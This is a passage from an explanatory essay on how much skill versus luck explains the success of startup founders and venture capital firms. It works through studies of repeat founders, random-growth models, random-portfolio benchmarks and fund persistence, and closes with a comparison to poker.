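and the average among those who failed is

*m* − *V*/(1 − *m*).

In the first row of the table, *m* is 0.209 and the rate after a success is 0.303. So *V* = 0.209 × (0.303 − 0.209) = 0.0196, and the standard deviation of founders' chances is about 14 percentage points. The predicted rate after a failure is 0.209 − 0.0196/0.791, or 18.4%.

These formulas hold however the chances are distributed. If the chances follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) with this mean and standard deviation, about a quarter of founders would have less than a 10% chance of success and about a tenth would have more than a 40% chance. Founders who succeeded twice in a row would have an average chance of 38% the third time.

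Founders who had previously failed succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with a predicted 18.4%. The gap is wider in the company rows, where the same method predicts 14.3% and 15.1% but the actual rates were 21.3% and 18.7%.

Experience could explain this. If every founder's chance of success rose by 2.7 points on a second company, a standard deviation in ability of about 12 points, instead of 14, would fit all three rates in the first row.

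Selection could also explain it. The study's totals imply that about 12% of successful founders appeared again in the data, compared with only 7% of those who failed. Gompers and his co-authors suggest that investors refuse to back the worst of the failed founders, which would raise the average among those who return. They also suspect that some of the best founders are too rich or too busy to start another company, so the data may understate the successful group's advantage.

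The gap in the first row may also be partly luck, since it is less than two standard errors.

### How many companies one founder would need

These differences are visible only across hundreds of founders. Suppose a founder has a 30% chance of success with each company and the average founder has 21%. An observer wants an 80% chance of recognising that she is better than average, and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly saying so about an average founder. The number of companies she must start is

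*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.21 × 0.79) + 0.842 × √(0.30 × 0.70)) / (0.30 − 0.21)]² ≈ 138.

Repeat founders in the sample started their second company an average of 5.3 years after their first. At that pace, one founder would need more than 700 years to start 138 companies.

If every repeat founder had the same 21% chance of success with each company, only 4.4% of them would succeed with both of their first two. That is still about 31 of the 708 repeat founders, so finding some with two successes doesn't show that founders differ in skill.

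### Choosing the right industry and year

Among computer companies founded in 1983, 52% went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. A founder can therefore succeed by choosing a good time to start or by doing better than others who started at the same time.

To separate market timing from managerial skill, Gompers and colleagues calculated the success rate for each industry and year, using only people who had founded a single company. They used these rates to predict how repeat founders' first companies would do. They counted the predicted part of each company's performance as market timing and the rest as managerial skill, though the rest also includes the quality of the idea and any luck that affected one company but not its rivals.

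Timing and managerial skill were both related to later success. Founders whose first company ranked at the 75th percentile for timing had a 30.5% chance of success with their next company, compared with 23.7% for those at the 25th percentile. For managerial skill, the chances were 30.5% and 23.4%.

The economists argue that timing is a skill because it persists from one company to the next. For every 10 percentage points that timing added to the predicted chance that a founder's first company would succeed, the success rate in the industry and year of her next company was 1.7 points higher. But 61% of second companies were in the same industry as the first, so a biotechnologist who stayed in biotechnology through its good years would look skilled at timing. Adjusting for industry and year reduced the 1.7 points to 0.2, which was not statistically significant. The adjustment may go too far,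 since a skilled founder would choose a good industry in a good year. Even so, the evidence that timing is a skill is weaker than the 1.7-point figure suggests.

### Whether success brings its own advantages

The original three rates are also consistent with founders having equal ability. Suppose everyone starts with a 20.9% chance of success, a success raises it to 30.3% by attracting money, staff and customers, and a failure leaves it unchanged. The predicted rate after a failure is then 20.9%, which is closer to the actual 21.8% than the 18.4% predicted by differences in ability alone. The urn in which each red ball drawn makes another red more likely works the same way.

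Gompers and colleagues think both skill and this kind of reinforcement matter. Their main evidence for reinforcement is that founders who timed their first company well tended to beat their industry rivals with the next, while founders who had beaten their rivals did not go on to show better timing. If the two skills merely went together, each should predict the other. They infer that a reputation for good timing helps a founder recruit engineers and persuade customers that the company will last. However, good timers could be a subset of good managers.

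The investors' experience gives a second clue. The table compares companies whose investors ranked at the 25th and 75th percentiles for experience.

| Founders | Success with less experienced investors | Success with more experienced investors |
|---|---|---|
| New | 14.3% | 20.9% |
| Had failed before | 17.7% | 25.9% |
| Had succeeded before | 31.6% | 32.2% |

Experienced investors made little difference to founders who had already succeeded. Such founders may have needed less help because they were skilled, or because their reputation already brought them what an experienced investor would have provided.

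Personal wealth is a less likely reason for repeat founders' success. They raised venture capital when their companies were about a year younger than new founders' companies, whether their earlier ones had succeeded or failed. Rich founders would be expected to raise it later, paying for the early stages themselves to keep more of the company. Repeat founders' companies also took about as long as new founders' to go from first funding to the stock market, so they don't seem to have succeeded by surviving longer on private wealth.

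Investors also did not pay more for shares in companies whose founders had succeeded before, after adjusting for the company's age, stage and industry. If past success made investors compete to fund these founders, the price should have been higher. This counts against one version of the reinforcement story, but founders with a good record may still have found it easier to hire people or win customers.

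The economists also tested whether investors knew more about founders whose first company had gone public, and so picked the best of them. If so, an investor who had backed the first company should have done especially well by backing the same founder again, but the economists found no such advantage.

A more convincing test would compare founders whose first companies barely went public with founders whose companies barely missed, as the study of research grants compared narrow winners with narrow losers. The two groups would have nearly equal ability, so most of any later difference between them would come from the first success itself.

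### Whether founders learn

Stories of founders who failed twice and then succeeded are poor evidence of learning. A founder whose chance of success stays at 21% has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, just as someone who buys more lottery tickets is more likely to win without getting better at lotteries. *Do entrepreneurs really learn?* (Frankish, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) makes this argument and adds that the supposed evidence for learning comes mostly from asking founders whether they have learned.

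They instead used bank records for 6,671 firms in England and Wales that opened accounts with Barclays in spring 2004. Three years later, 49% of the firms were still trading. They looked for three signs of learning.

Firms lasted longer if their owners had run a business before, but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for other characteristics, including the owner's age. Firms with older owners lasted longer, up to an owner's age of about 53, and older people were also more likely to have owned a business before.

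The second was whether sales became steadier as owners gained experience. They did after about the first six months, but did not consistently get steadier after that.

The third was whether owners learned to avoid overdrawing their accounts without permission, which is expensive and prompts a warning from the bank. Between the first six months and the last, the share of firms doing this rose from 30% to 34%, and the average share of time they spent overdrawn this way rose from 3.7% to 8.0%. The increase remained after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between firms. Owners may not have learned, but a firm running out of money may overdraw even if its owner understands the cost well.

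Only the first test concerns people who start another business. The other two follow each owner in a single business for three years, and Frankish and colleagues accept that some owners may learn, or that learning may take longer than that.

Lafontaine and Shaw (2016), in *Serial Entrepreneurship*, found more benefit from experience. They studied all retail goods and services businesses that opened in Texas between 1990 and 2011. Roberto (2014), in *Do Entrepreneurs Do Better In Their Second Attempt at a New Venture?*, cites 2.4 million openings and 2.2 million closures. Repeat founders ran 25.6% of the businesses, and previous experience made their next business last longer. An earlier version of *Serial Entrepreneurship* found that experience in the same sector helped most.

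People who start a second business may have been better at running one all along, so Lafontaine and Shaw also compared successive businesses with the same owner. This removes differences in ability that don't change over time, but it can overstate how much owners learn. Many people open a second business because the first has closed, so repeat founders' first businesses include unusually many that closed early. Regression to the mean would then make their next businesses last longer on average even if nobody had learned anything.

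Other studies that tried to separate learning from ability mostly found that ability matters more. Rocha, Carneiro and Amorim Varum (2015), in *Serial entrepreneurship, learning by doing and self-selection*, tracked almost 220,000 people after they left their first business. More than 35,000 of them started another. Repeat founders' businesses lasted longer, but mainly because abler people were more likely to start again. *Selection and Serial Entrepreneurs*, which used a long-running American survey, also found that ability mattered more, with signs of learning only when the new business was in a closely related sector. *No entrepreneur steps in the same river twice* (2022) compared people by how many businesses they had started and how different the industries were. It found that experience did little to make later businesses last longer.

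Shaw and Sørensen (2017), in *The Productivity Advantage of Serial Entrepreneurs*, found that repeat founders' businesses started with higher sales than new founders' businesses, and also with more capital and staff. Sales then grew at about the same rate in both groups during the first year. The higher initial sales could reflect lessons from an earlier business or the extra resources.

Failure may help founders less than business experience in general. Frankish and colleagues cite a 2006 German study in which people with earlier business experience did better, but those whose earlier business had failed did worse. Founders backed by venture capital did about as well after a failure as new founders. The difference may be that investors turn away weaker founders, whereas many small businesses can open without an investor's approval.

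### New firms as gamblers

If some founders are better at running companies, we might expect their companies to grow faster year after year. Coad, Frankish and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Growth Paths and Survival Chances*, using a similar set of Barclays records and a model called gambler's ruin. In this model, a firm gains and loses resources by chance and closes when they run out.

Suppose a firm gains or loses one chip every six months with equal probability, and closes when it has none left. If it starts with two chips, it has a 55% chance of closing within five years. If it starts with four, the chance is 23%, although its owner is no more skilled. A founder who made money from her first company could therefore keep her second one going longer simply by starting with more money.

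In this example, a firm with four chips can't close before the end of its second year, while a firm with two can close after one. Closure rates in the bank data followed a similar pattern, peaking after about two years among firms with above-average starting sales and much earlier among smaller firms.

To test whether growth was random, the researchers took the 2,184 firms that had survived for five years. They marked each firm's growth as above or below the median in each of the four years after its first, which gives 16 possible sequences. If growth were random, each sequence would occur in 6.25% of firms. The actual shares ranged from 5.2% to 7.6%.

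The researchers calculated that random shares should fall between 6.11% and 6.39%, so all 16 appeared to differ from chance. But this range is too narrow. Each share has a standard error of √(0.0625 × 0.9375 / 2,184), or 0.52 percentage points, so the range should be about 5.2% to 7.3%, and only two sequences fall outside it. A joint test of all 16 shares still rejects exact equality at about the 1% level, so growth was close to random but probably not completely random.

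If some firms reliably grew faster than others, four good years or four bad years in a row should be especially common. The share of firms with either pattern was 13.7%, compared with 12.5% expected by chance, a difference of less than two standard errors.

However, the test left out firms that closed in their first five years. Firms were more likely to close after poor growth, so the test probably missed many with persistently bad results. The survivors' growth could look random even if growth among all new firms did not.

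Survival was much less random than growth. About a quarter of firms with four years of below-median growth closed in the sixth year, compared with about 6% of those with four years of above-median growth. Even among firms with the same current sales, past growth was related to survival. This doesn't fit the simplest version of gambler's ruin, in which only the current number of chips matters, possibly because owners are more willing to continue when sales have been rising.

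### The dispute over random growth

*Growth paths and survival chances* (2013), the published version of the study, covers 6,247 start-ups and reaches the same conclusions. In *Firm growth and the illusion of randomness*, Derbyshire and Garnsey (2014) reply that researchers' methods can make growth look random when it isn't. They also object to treating entrepreneurship as gambling.

For example, suppose every firm spends one year developing a product and the next year selling it, and firms begin this cycle at different times. Each owner could explain the firm's good and bad years, but someone who didn't know about the cycle might see only a mixture of ups and downs. Marking growth only as above or below the median also treats a firm just above it the same as one whose sales tripled.

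As a check, the researchers adjusted growth for characteristics of the firm and its founder. Sequences of four good years and four bad years then became far more common than chance would predict. The researchers dismissed this result because they thought the adjustment had created the pattern by introducing a fixed difference between firms. If they are right, the result is not evidence for or against skill. But it shows that the answer can depend heavily on how researchers prepare the data.

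Coad, Frankish and colleagues responded in *Are firm growth paths random?* (2015) with clarifications and some new evidence, and Derbyshire and Garnsey replied again the same year. In *Predicting new venture survival and growth* (2016), Coad and colleagues followed 6,579 British firms for ten years and found that growth became harder to predict in the years after a firm started. If a few years of results revealed which firms were well run, we would expect growth to become easier to predict.

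*Taking the entrepreneur out of entrepreneurship*, a later essay, goes further and argues that random growth and access to money best explain how new firms perform. It criticises a review of the field for concentrating on founders' talents and leaving out chance.

That conclusion is stronger than the bank data support. The original study described chance as the main influence on growth, not the only one, and it measured sales rather than profits. *Systematic Differences and Random Rates* considers how firms can differ in lasting ways even when their growth looks random. For example, one shop may keep 20% of its sales as profit while another keeps 5%, even though sales at both rise and fall unpredictably. Their growth rates would look alike, but the first shop would earn four times as much from the same sales.

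## Venture capital portfolios compared with random picks

One founder would need centuries to start enough companies to prove an edge, but a venture capital firm may back more than a dozen in a single fund. If some people are better than others at choosing startups, investors' records should show it sooner than founders' records would.

### How a venture fund makes its money

A venture capital firm raises a fund from pension funds, universities, wealthy families and other outside investors. It buys shares in young companies, usually in the fund's first few years, and aims to sell them within about ten. The firm keeps a yearly fee and a share of any profit, and the outside investors receive the rest. The firm usually starts raising its next fund three to five years into the current one.

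Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018), in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, studied investments that American venture firms made between 1961 and 2008. The average fund backed about 18 companies. About 20% of investments ended with the company going public, and another 31% with it being acquired. They cite earlier research on 246 American and Canadian investments, in which the average return in the United States was more than 400% when a company went public and 143% when another company bought it. The most common outcome in that research was a write-off, which usually lost nearly all the money invested.

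Suppose a fund invests equal amounts in 20 companies. Four go public and return an average of five times the stake, six find buyers and return 2.43 times the stake, and ten return nothing. The fund gets back about 1.73 times what it invested, and 58% of that money comes from the four companies that went public. Because their fivefold return is an average, one of them may be worth more than the other three together. Returns are heavy-tailed because an investor can lose no more than the stake but can gain many times as much.

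Funds' results also differ widely. Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Capital Fund Performance Analysis Reveals Industry Remains Top-Heavy* (2026) reports figures from Carta, which keeps records for startups and funds. By the end of 2025, a fund started in 2019 was worth 3.01 times the money paid in at the 90th percentile and 1.9 times at the 75th. Much of this value is still on paper, since most funds started since 2017 are still active, according to Carta's *VC Fund Performance* (2026). The best funds' managers may have chosen better companies, but some funds would have come out far ahead even if every manager had picked at random.

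### Replacing each company with a random one

In *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026), Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen compared investors' results with those of random picks. They used Crunchbase, a database of publicly announced funding rounds, and included startups founded between 2010 and 2022. Their sample had 8,249 investors, each with at least two investments. Startups typically raise money in a seed round, then in Series A, B and C rounds, and the researchers analysed each step between rounds separately.

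Each company's score was the amount it raised in its next round divided by the amount it raised in the current one. A company that raised $5 million and then $15 million scored 3, and a company that raised nothing more within three years scored 0. An investor's score was the unweighted average of its portfolio companies' scores.

The researchers then replaced every company in a portfolio with one drawn at random from those that had raised money in the same year, industry and region. They calculated the new average and repeated the process 1,000 times for every investor. This gave the range of scores each investor could have expected from picking the same number of companies at random in the same markets.

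Random portfolios should be drawn from the same markets as the fund they are compared with, because similar companies tend to succeed or fail together. In *Beyond Picking Winners*, Liang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) simulated portfolios of companies with correlated outcomes. They found that the correlation left the average number of successes unchanged but made very high numbers more likely. A fund that specialises in one industry can therefore have extraordinary results without choosing better companies than its rivals.

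Real and random portfolios had similar scores at every stage. Scores of 5 or more were no more common among the real ones. About 18% of portfolios scored zero because none of their companies raised another round in time. This share was about 2 percentage points lower for real portfolios than for random ones.

To test such differences, Knicker and colleagues measured the widest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which give the share of portfolios below each score. Among high scores, the gap was no wider than chance would produce, apart from fluctuations at the very top, where there were few data. Among low scores, the gap was statistically significant once the comparison included typical low results as well as the very worst. Even this small advantage is uncertain, because a company that is profitable and needs no more money also scores zero.

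### What chance predicts for the top investor

Someone always comes first, so a winner's score needs a stricter test for skill than the score of an investor chosen in advance. Suppose 100 investors pick companies at random, and each has a 1% chance of scoring 20, a 9% chance of scoring 5 and a 90% chance of scoring 1. A score of 20 is far above the average of 1.55, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of the hundred will get it. The winner's expected score is about 14.5, and a score of 20 is less than one standard deviation above that. The investor in tenth place has an expected score of about 3.2.

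Knicker and colleagues calculated the same kind of benchmark for every rank. Among *N* investors who pick at random, the probability density of the score *M* for the investor in place *k* is proportional to

*S*(*M*)^(*k* − 1) × *ρ*(*M*) × *F*(*M*)^(*N* − *k*).

Here *ρ*(*M*) is the density of random portfolios at *M*, *S*(*M*) is the chance of a higher score and *F*(*M*) is the chance of a lower one. The formula multiplies these because *k* − 1 investors must score above *M*, one must score *M*, and the other *N* − *k* must score below it.

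Most of the real investors were within two standard deviations of the benchmark for their rank. Those near the bottom did about as well as chance predicts, and those near the top tended to do slightly worse than chance predicts. One possible reason is that investors often back the same companies, so their portfolios offer fewer independent chances of an extreme score than random portfolios, which the computer draws separately.

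### How skill could escape this test

The study tests whether good results cluster among certain investors more than they would by chance. It can't show whether venture capitalists choose better than someone picking startups at random, because every company in the pool had already attracted venture capital. The real and random portfolios have the same average score by construction.

Nanda (2025), in *Discussion of "Machine Learning about Venture Capital Choices"*, describes a study of more than 120,000 French startups from 1998 to 2010, in which researchers trained a model to predict which startups would succeed. Venture capitalists had funded some companies that were predictably poor by the model's estimates, and had missed some predictable successes. One investor could therefore choose better than another, though the study measured companies' survival and revenue, not investors' returns.

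The size of the next funding round is also a poor measure of what investors earn. Suppose a startup sells 20% of its shares for $10 million, which values the whole company at $50 million. If it later raises another $10 million by selling 5%, it scores 1, although the first investors' stake is now worth $38 million. If it instead raises $30 million by selling 40%, it scores 3, although their stake is worth only $9 million. Knicker and colleagues had no valuations, so they had to assume that companies sell the same share of themselves each time. A company that is bought before raising more money would apparently score zero, however much the buyer paid.

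Even perfect data on returns might not reveal skill. Suppose 8,249 investors each back 20 companies. One investor in ten is skilled, and 3% of the companies these investors choose become big winners, compared with 2% for everyone else. About 70 investors would then have three or more big winners. If they all picked at random from the same companies, 2.1% of which are big winners, about 67 would. Luck alone typically moves this count by about eight in either direction, so a difference of three would go unnoticed, even though the skilled investors pick big winners 50% more often than the others.

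Identifying one of these skilled investors would be just as hard. An observer would need to see the results of about 1,400 companies she backed, or 70 funds, by the calculation used earlier for founders.

The ranking also has the same fault as ranking poker players by raw win rate, since short records are the most likely to be extreme. The benchmark for each rank combines portfolios of all sizes, so a long record earns no extra credit. Dividing each score by its standard error, as the online poker study did, would make skilled investors with many companies more likely to stand out.

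Knicker and colleagues show that a spectacular portfolio is weak evidence of skill by itself, because random picking produces equally spectacular ones. But they say that their results should not count as definitive evidence that individual managers lack skill.

### Separating lasting advantages from luck

A more direct test is to follow the same firms from one fund to the next. Korteweg and Sørensen (2017) did this in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, using 1,924 funds that 831 firms raised between 1969 and 2001. The sample included 842 venture funds, and most of the others bought established companies or invested in property or other funds. All the funds had sold their investments, so their results were final.

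A venture firm usually starts a new fund while the previous one is still running, and two funds from the same firm overlap by an average of 5.8 years. If both own internet companies during a boom, both will do well, even if the firm's later funds do no better than anyone else's. The correlation between one fund and the next therefore overstates how long an advantage lasts.

To separate these effects, Korteweg and Sørensen divide the variation in a fund's ten-year return into three parts. The firm's lasting advantage or disadvantage, γ, adds the same amount every year in every fund it runs. The yearly effect, η, is different each year but the same for all the funds a firm is running at the time. The remainder, ε, is luck that affects only one fund. The returns are on a logarithmic scale, so that yearly returns add up to the total. The variance of the total is

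Var(*y*) = 100σ²(γ) + 10σ²(η) + σ²(ε).

The same γ counts ten times, which multiplies its variance by 10², while the variances of ten independent yearly effects simply add. Two funds from one firm that overlap for *N* years have a covariance of 100σ²(γ) + *N*σ²(η). If they don't overlap, they share only the lasting part. The increase in covariance with each year of overlap shows how large the yearly effect is. For venture funds, the simpler version of the model gives these estimates:

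| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between firms | 0.243 | 3.5% |
| Yearly effects | 0.675 | 9.7% |
| Luck specific to one fund | 6.015 | 86.8% |
| **Total** | **6.933** | **100%** |

When two venture funds from the same firm overlap by the average amount, yearly effects account for about 62% of the covariance between them. Most of the apparent persistence in this version of the model therefore does not come from lasting differences between firms.

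The lasting differences are still large enough to matter to an investor. A venture firm at the 75th percentile of lasting advantage has an expected return about 6.6 percentage points a year higher than one at the 25th. Across all types of fund, the gap is 7 to 8 points. Over ten years, $100 grows to $259 at 10% a year and to $464 at 16.6%.

### Why a large gap takes dozens of funds to see

In an earlier version of the study, Korteweg and Sorensen (2014) estimated that an outside investor would need to see 25 to 50 past funds to identify a top-quartile venture firm with reasonable certainty. In the published version, they put the number at 25 or more. This is compatible with a large gap between firms, because the gap is estimated from the records of hundreds of firms, while identifying a good firm depends on that firm's record alone.

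They illustrate this with 60 firms that each make two investments. Half of the 120 investments succeed. If every investment had the same 50% chance, about 15 firms would have no successes, 30 would have one and 15 would have two. Suppose instead that 20 firms fall into each group, and that a much larger sample shows the same pattern. Some firms must then be better than others, and the results would fit a model in which firms' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Yet a firm with two successes would have only a 70% chance of being in the top third by underlying chance of success.

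Skill matters much less relative to luck in venture funds. Yearly effects and luck together give a fund's annual return a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, four times the 6.6-point gap. Lasting differences between firms account for only 3.5% of the variance, so a firm that beat the average by 30 points a year with one fund would be expected to beat it by only about one point a year with a later fund that doesn't overlap.

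Averaging a firm's results over *n* separate funds reduces the variance from noise from 6.69 to 6.69/*n*. This equals the lasting variance of 0.243 when *n* is about 28, so lasting differences account for half of the variance between firms' average results only at about 28 funds per firm. A firm that started a new fund every three years would take about 80 years to reach 28, and the median venture firm in the data had just one.

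The full model, which also allows for skewed returns and uncertain estimates, gives lower chances of identifying a top firm from its record. After five funds, a venture firm with a top-quartile record has a 37% chance of also being in the top quartile for expected returns, compared with 25% for a firm chosen at random. After 50 funds, the chance is still only 53%. Korteweg and Sørensen conclude that outside investors also need information such as the results of individual deals and partners.

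The 2014 version calls the lasting differences "skill", while the published version calls them "long-term persistence". "Long-term persistence" is safer because anything that helps a firm in every fund, such as a famous name, would produce the same differences.

### Early success and access to deals

Nanda, Samila and Sorenson tested whether early success itself gives a venture firm an advantage. They studied 46,013 investments, according to IESE (2019), a business school where one of them worked. For each extra company that went public among a firm's first ten investments, the share of its later companies that went public was about 1.5 percentage points higher. This difference shrank as firms made more investments, and little of it remained after the 60th.

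About half of this persistence disappeared when the researchers compared investments in the same year, state, industry and stage of development. This helps answer the objection that the random-portfolio study removed any skill in choosing the year, industry and region by matching companies on them. Nanda and colleagues found no sign that successful firms had this skill. Firms whose first investments were in successful markets chose no better than other firms when they moved into new markets. The matching therefore probably removed more luck than skill.

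The researchers also tested whether firms' early success came from choosing or advising companies well. They ignored each firm's own first ten companies and measured how often other investors' companies in the same markets went public. This rate predicted the firm's later success about as well as its own early record did. The firm had neither chosen nor advised those other companies, so the results suggest that being in the right market at the right time was enough to give it a lasting advantage.

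Nanda and colleagues think this advantage comes mainly from access to better deals. A founder with several offers may accept a lower price from a prestigious investor. Other venture firms also invite successful firms to invest alongside them. Chris Dixon, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, has said that success in venture capital is about 10% picking companies and 90% finding the right deals and getting founders to choose his firm.

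Firms invested differently after early success. For each additional company among a firm's first ten that went public or was acquired, the firm's later deals had about 4% more co-investors. The share of its later investments made in a company's first funding round, when prospects are hardest to judge, was also 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points lower. Adjusting for changes like these removed 57% to 74% of the persistence that remained within markets.

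The evidence for access is indirect, because the data don't show which deals a firm wanted but couldn't join. A firm with more money after an early success might prefer later rounds and larger groups for other reasons. Later investments are also more likely to end in a sale or a stock market listing. But the shares usually cost more, so a higher success rate may not mean higher returns. The study also counted every listing equally, so it could have missed a talent for finding the few enormous winners that matter most to a fund.

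### Whether persistence has lasted

Korteweg and Sørensen's funds all date from 2001 or earlier, and persistence among venture firms was already weaker in the later half of their data. *Has persistence persisted in private equity?* (Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2023) uses more recent records of payments between funds and their investors. The records cover 1,408 American venture funds started between 1984 and 2015, with results up to the end of 2020. Harris and colleagues ranked each fund's returns, relative to the stock market, against those of other funds started in the same year.

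The table shows how often venture funds started after 2000 reached the top quartile, depending on how the same firm's previous fund had ranked. If the previous fund's rank did not help predict the next fund's, every figure would be about 25%.

| Results used to rank the previous fund | Previous fund in top quartile | Previous fund in bottom quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Final or latest available | 44.4% | 7.8% |
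| Known when the firm was raising the new fund | 30.4% | 13.3% |

Measured by final results, persistence had hardly weakened, since the figure for successful firms before 2001 was 46.2%. But outside investors have to commit money to the next fund before they know the final results of the last one. At that point, many of that fund's companies are unsold and their values are estimates. The 30.4% is only about 1.6 standard errors above 25%, so on its own it is weak evidence of persistence.

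Average returns give somewhat stronger evidence. When the previous fund looked top-quartile at the time of fundraising, the next one returned an average of 37% more than the same money would have earned in the American stock market, compared with 5% more when the previous fund looked bottom-quartile. The difference was statistically significant.

Consecutive funds overlap and may own shares in the same companies, so Harris and colleagues also compared each fund with the one two before it, where shared holdings are less likely. For funds started after 2000, a 10% better result in the earlier fund was associated with a result about 1.8% better in the later one, and this link was also statistically significant. Shared investments are therefore unlikely to explain all of the persistence, which could reflect either lasting skill or a lasting reputation.

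Firms could earn good returns without a good record. First funds started after 2000 returned an average of 45% more than the stock market, at least as much as funds from firms whose previous fund had looked top-quartile. Harris and colleagues suggest that experienced investors may have started some of these first funds after leaving established firms, bringing their own records and contacts.

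## Where startups resemble poker and where they do not

The records of founders and investors show lasting differences, but one person's record is almost never long enough to separate skill from luck. This combination is the basis for comparing startups to poker in *Entrepreneurship: a game of poker, not roulette*, an article 80,000 Hours credits to Carl Shulman, its director of careers research in early 2012. Shulman argues that even the best poker player can't count on winning on a given night, but measurable differences between players predict who will earn more on average. He thinks the same is true of founders, so anyone considering a startup should first look for such differences, as a player looks at her cards, and be ready to walk away.

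Shulman's main evidence is the Canadian invention grades and the success rates of second companies. He adds two weaker arguments in the 80,000 Hours article. The first, from the physicist Steve Hsu, is that the three richest people in the world in 2009 were probably all in the top 1% for intelligence. But about 80 million people are in the top 1%, and almost none of them are billionaires. The second is that about half the founders chosen by two startup incubators, which invest in very young companies, had studied computer science, and 27% had attended a top American university. Those figures don't show which founders succeeded after the incubators picked them. Shulman also concedes in a footnote that founders who have succeeded before may do well partly because they find it easier to raise money.

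Ben West's *You are a Lottery Ticket* (2015) uses some of the same facts to argue that success depends mostly on things outside a founder's control. West, who was starting a company himself, accepts that founders differ, but he thinks skill raises the chance of success only modestly, from perhaps 20% to 30%, and that choosing a growing industry matters more than running the company well. He cites a study in which a company's industry explained 19% of the variance in profitability and everything else about the company explained 32%. This is poor support for his view, since the second figure is larger and almost half the variance remains unexplained. A commenter pointed out that the average company in the study had assets of about $500 million, so these were not startups.

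### Two meanings of luck

West also argues that founding a company must involve luck, because investors expect founders to show commitment by taking shares instead of a full salary. A commenter whom West addresses as Paul replied that payment in shares suggests the opposite, because investors want founders to gain from good work, which makes most sense when the result depends on the founder.

West answered that by luck he meant how much results could vary, as judged beforehand. Paul then imagined a world in which a company's value depends only on its founder's skill, and every founder knows how skilled she is. Founders there would be happy to take shares, and their payoffs would vary enormously without any luck.

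The equation Var(*X*) = Var(*s*) + Var(*e*) splits the variance in results into a part from skill, *s*, and a part from luck, *e*. In Paul's world, all of it comes from skill. An investor who can't observe *s* still faces the whole variance, so backing a founder feels like buying a lottery ticket even though the founder knows what will happen. A wide range of results is therefore not evidence of luck by itself. West and Paul eventually agreed that they differed mainly about how much skill matters. If greater skill raises a founder's chance of success from 20% to 30%, that partly supports both views, because the better founder succeeds 50% more often but still fails 70% of the time.

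West's title reverses that of a class taught by the investor Peter Thiel, "You Are Not a Lottery Ticket". According to the notes in *Peter Thiel's CS183*, Thiel imagined starting Facebook 1,000 times under identical conditions. A thousand successes would point to skill, and a single success to luck. But a thousand successes could also mean that any competent founder would have done well in that market. Measuring the founder's skill would also require restarting the company with other founders.

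### Hidden information and the choice of table

Poker players bet without seeing their opponents' cards, and founders start companies without knowing what rivals are building or whether customers will pay. Experienced investors also struggle to predict which startups will succeed. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examines the scores that partners at one large, successful venture firm gave companies when first investing in them. The correlation between a company's score and its eventual return was only 0.1, so the scores did little to separate future stars from future failures among the companies the firm chose. The partners had already turned down the proposals they liked least, which would lower the correlation even if their judgement was good.

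Unlike a poker player, a founder can't list all the possibilities she faces. Once a poker player has seen her own two cards, her opponent can hold any of 1,225 combinations, and his betting makes some of them more likely than others.

Choosing a market is like choosing a poker table. Good poker players make much of their money by sitting down with bad ones, and West thinks founders should choose industries with the same care. His example is Jeff Bezos, who came from finance, not bookselling, and started Amazon after noticing that internet use was growing fast and that online shops had a tax advantage. Salanave, in *Why Luck, Talent And Money Shape Startup Growth In Counter-Intuitive Ways*, also writes of joining "the right table", but stresses that no company controls when a market takes off. Google was not the first search engine and Facebook was not the first social network. Both started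 early enough to learn the business before broadband brought the customers, but not so early that they ran out of money first.

Startups resemble poker less than they seem to, because a poker table has a fixed number of seats. A promising market attracts more founders, as Paul pointed out, and their competition can remove much of the advantage of entering it. The records of repeat founders also contain little evidence that they can keep choosing good markets.

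### Folding and staged finance

Startups most closely resemble poker in that investors, like players, commit money in stages. A poker player pays a little to see the next card and folds if it doesn't help. Venture capitalists pay for the next step in a company's development, look at the result and then decide whether to pay for another.

Kerr and colleagues show with a small example why this matters. A project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so its expected value is 0.01 × 10,000 − 110 = −$10 and nobody should fund it. Now add a test that gives a good result one time in ten. After a good result, the chance of success is 10%, and after a bad one it is zero. With a good result in hand, the project is worth

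0.10 × 10,000 − 110 = $890,

so the opportunity to run the test is worth 0.10 × 890 = $89. If the test costs $20, the investor gains $69 on average. The project is no more likely to succeed than before, but nine times in ten the investor saves the $110.

Deciding when to stop funding a company is therefore a large part of an investor's skill, just as deciding when to fold is a large part of a poker player's. Kerr and colleagues write that some of the best venture firms abandon companies more often than most, partly because they are good at designing tests and acting on the results.

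Unlike poker players, founders can choose which uncertainty to resolve first. TerraPower, a nuclear energy company, could simulate the inside of its reactor on a supercomputer before anyone spent billions on a real one. Cheaper tests also allow more attempts. Industry observers described internet companies that would once have cost $5 million to set up but cost less than $50,000 a decade later.

But a founder loses far more by folding than an investor does. The investor in the example loses $20 and moves on to the next project, while the founder may have lost several years. The two can also disagree about when to stop, because an investor who needs an enormous return may close a company that could have given its founder a decent living.

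A startup may have to fold a good hand because it runs out of money while investors are avoiding its industry. Investors call this financing risk. Under the usual rules of poker, a player who has bet all her chips stays in until the last card and can still win the part of the pot she has matched. A startup can reduce its financing risk by raising more money at a time, but investors then have fewer chances to stop funding it.

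### A few rounds with very unequal prizes

An online poker player can play thousands of hands in a month. *Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues, 2025) found that American companies backed by venture capital lasted an average of 7.4 years before they closed, were acquired or went public. At that pace, a founder could take about five companies from start to finish in a 40-year career.

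The blog post *Roulette, Startups, and the paradox of the infinite bankroll* puts the share of companies in a venture fund that achieve the desired huge results at 9%. With a 9% chance each time, a founder who makes five attempts has only a 38% chance of at least one such result. The post nevertheless advises readers to treat their whole life as the game and keep trying, and claims that this guarantees success in the end.

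Startup payoffs are also much more unequal than the results of poker hands. Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, found that founders backed by venture capital received an average of $5.8 million from the sale or public offering of their companies. Almost three-quarters received nothing, and a few received more than a billion dollars.

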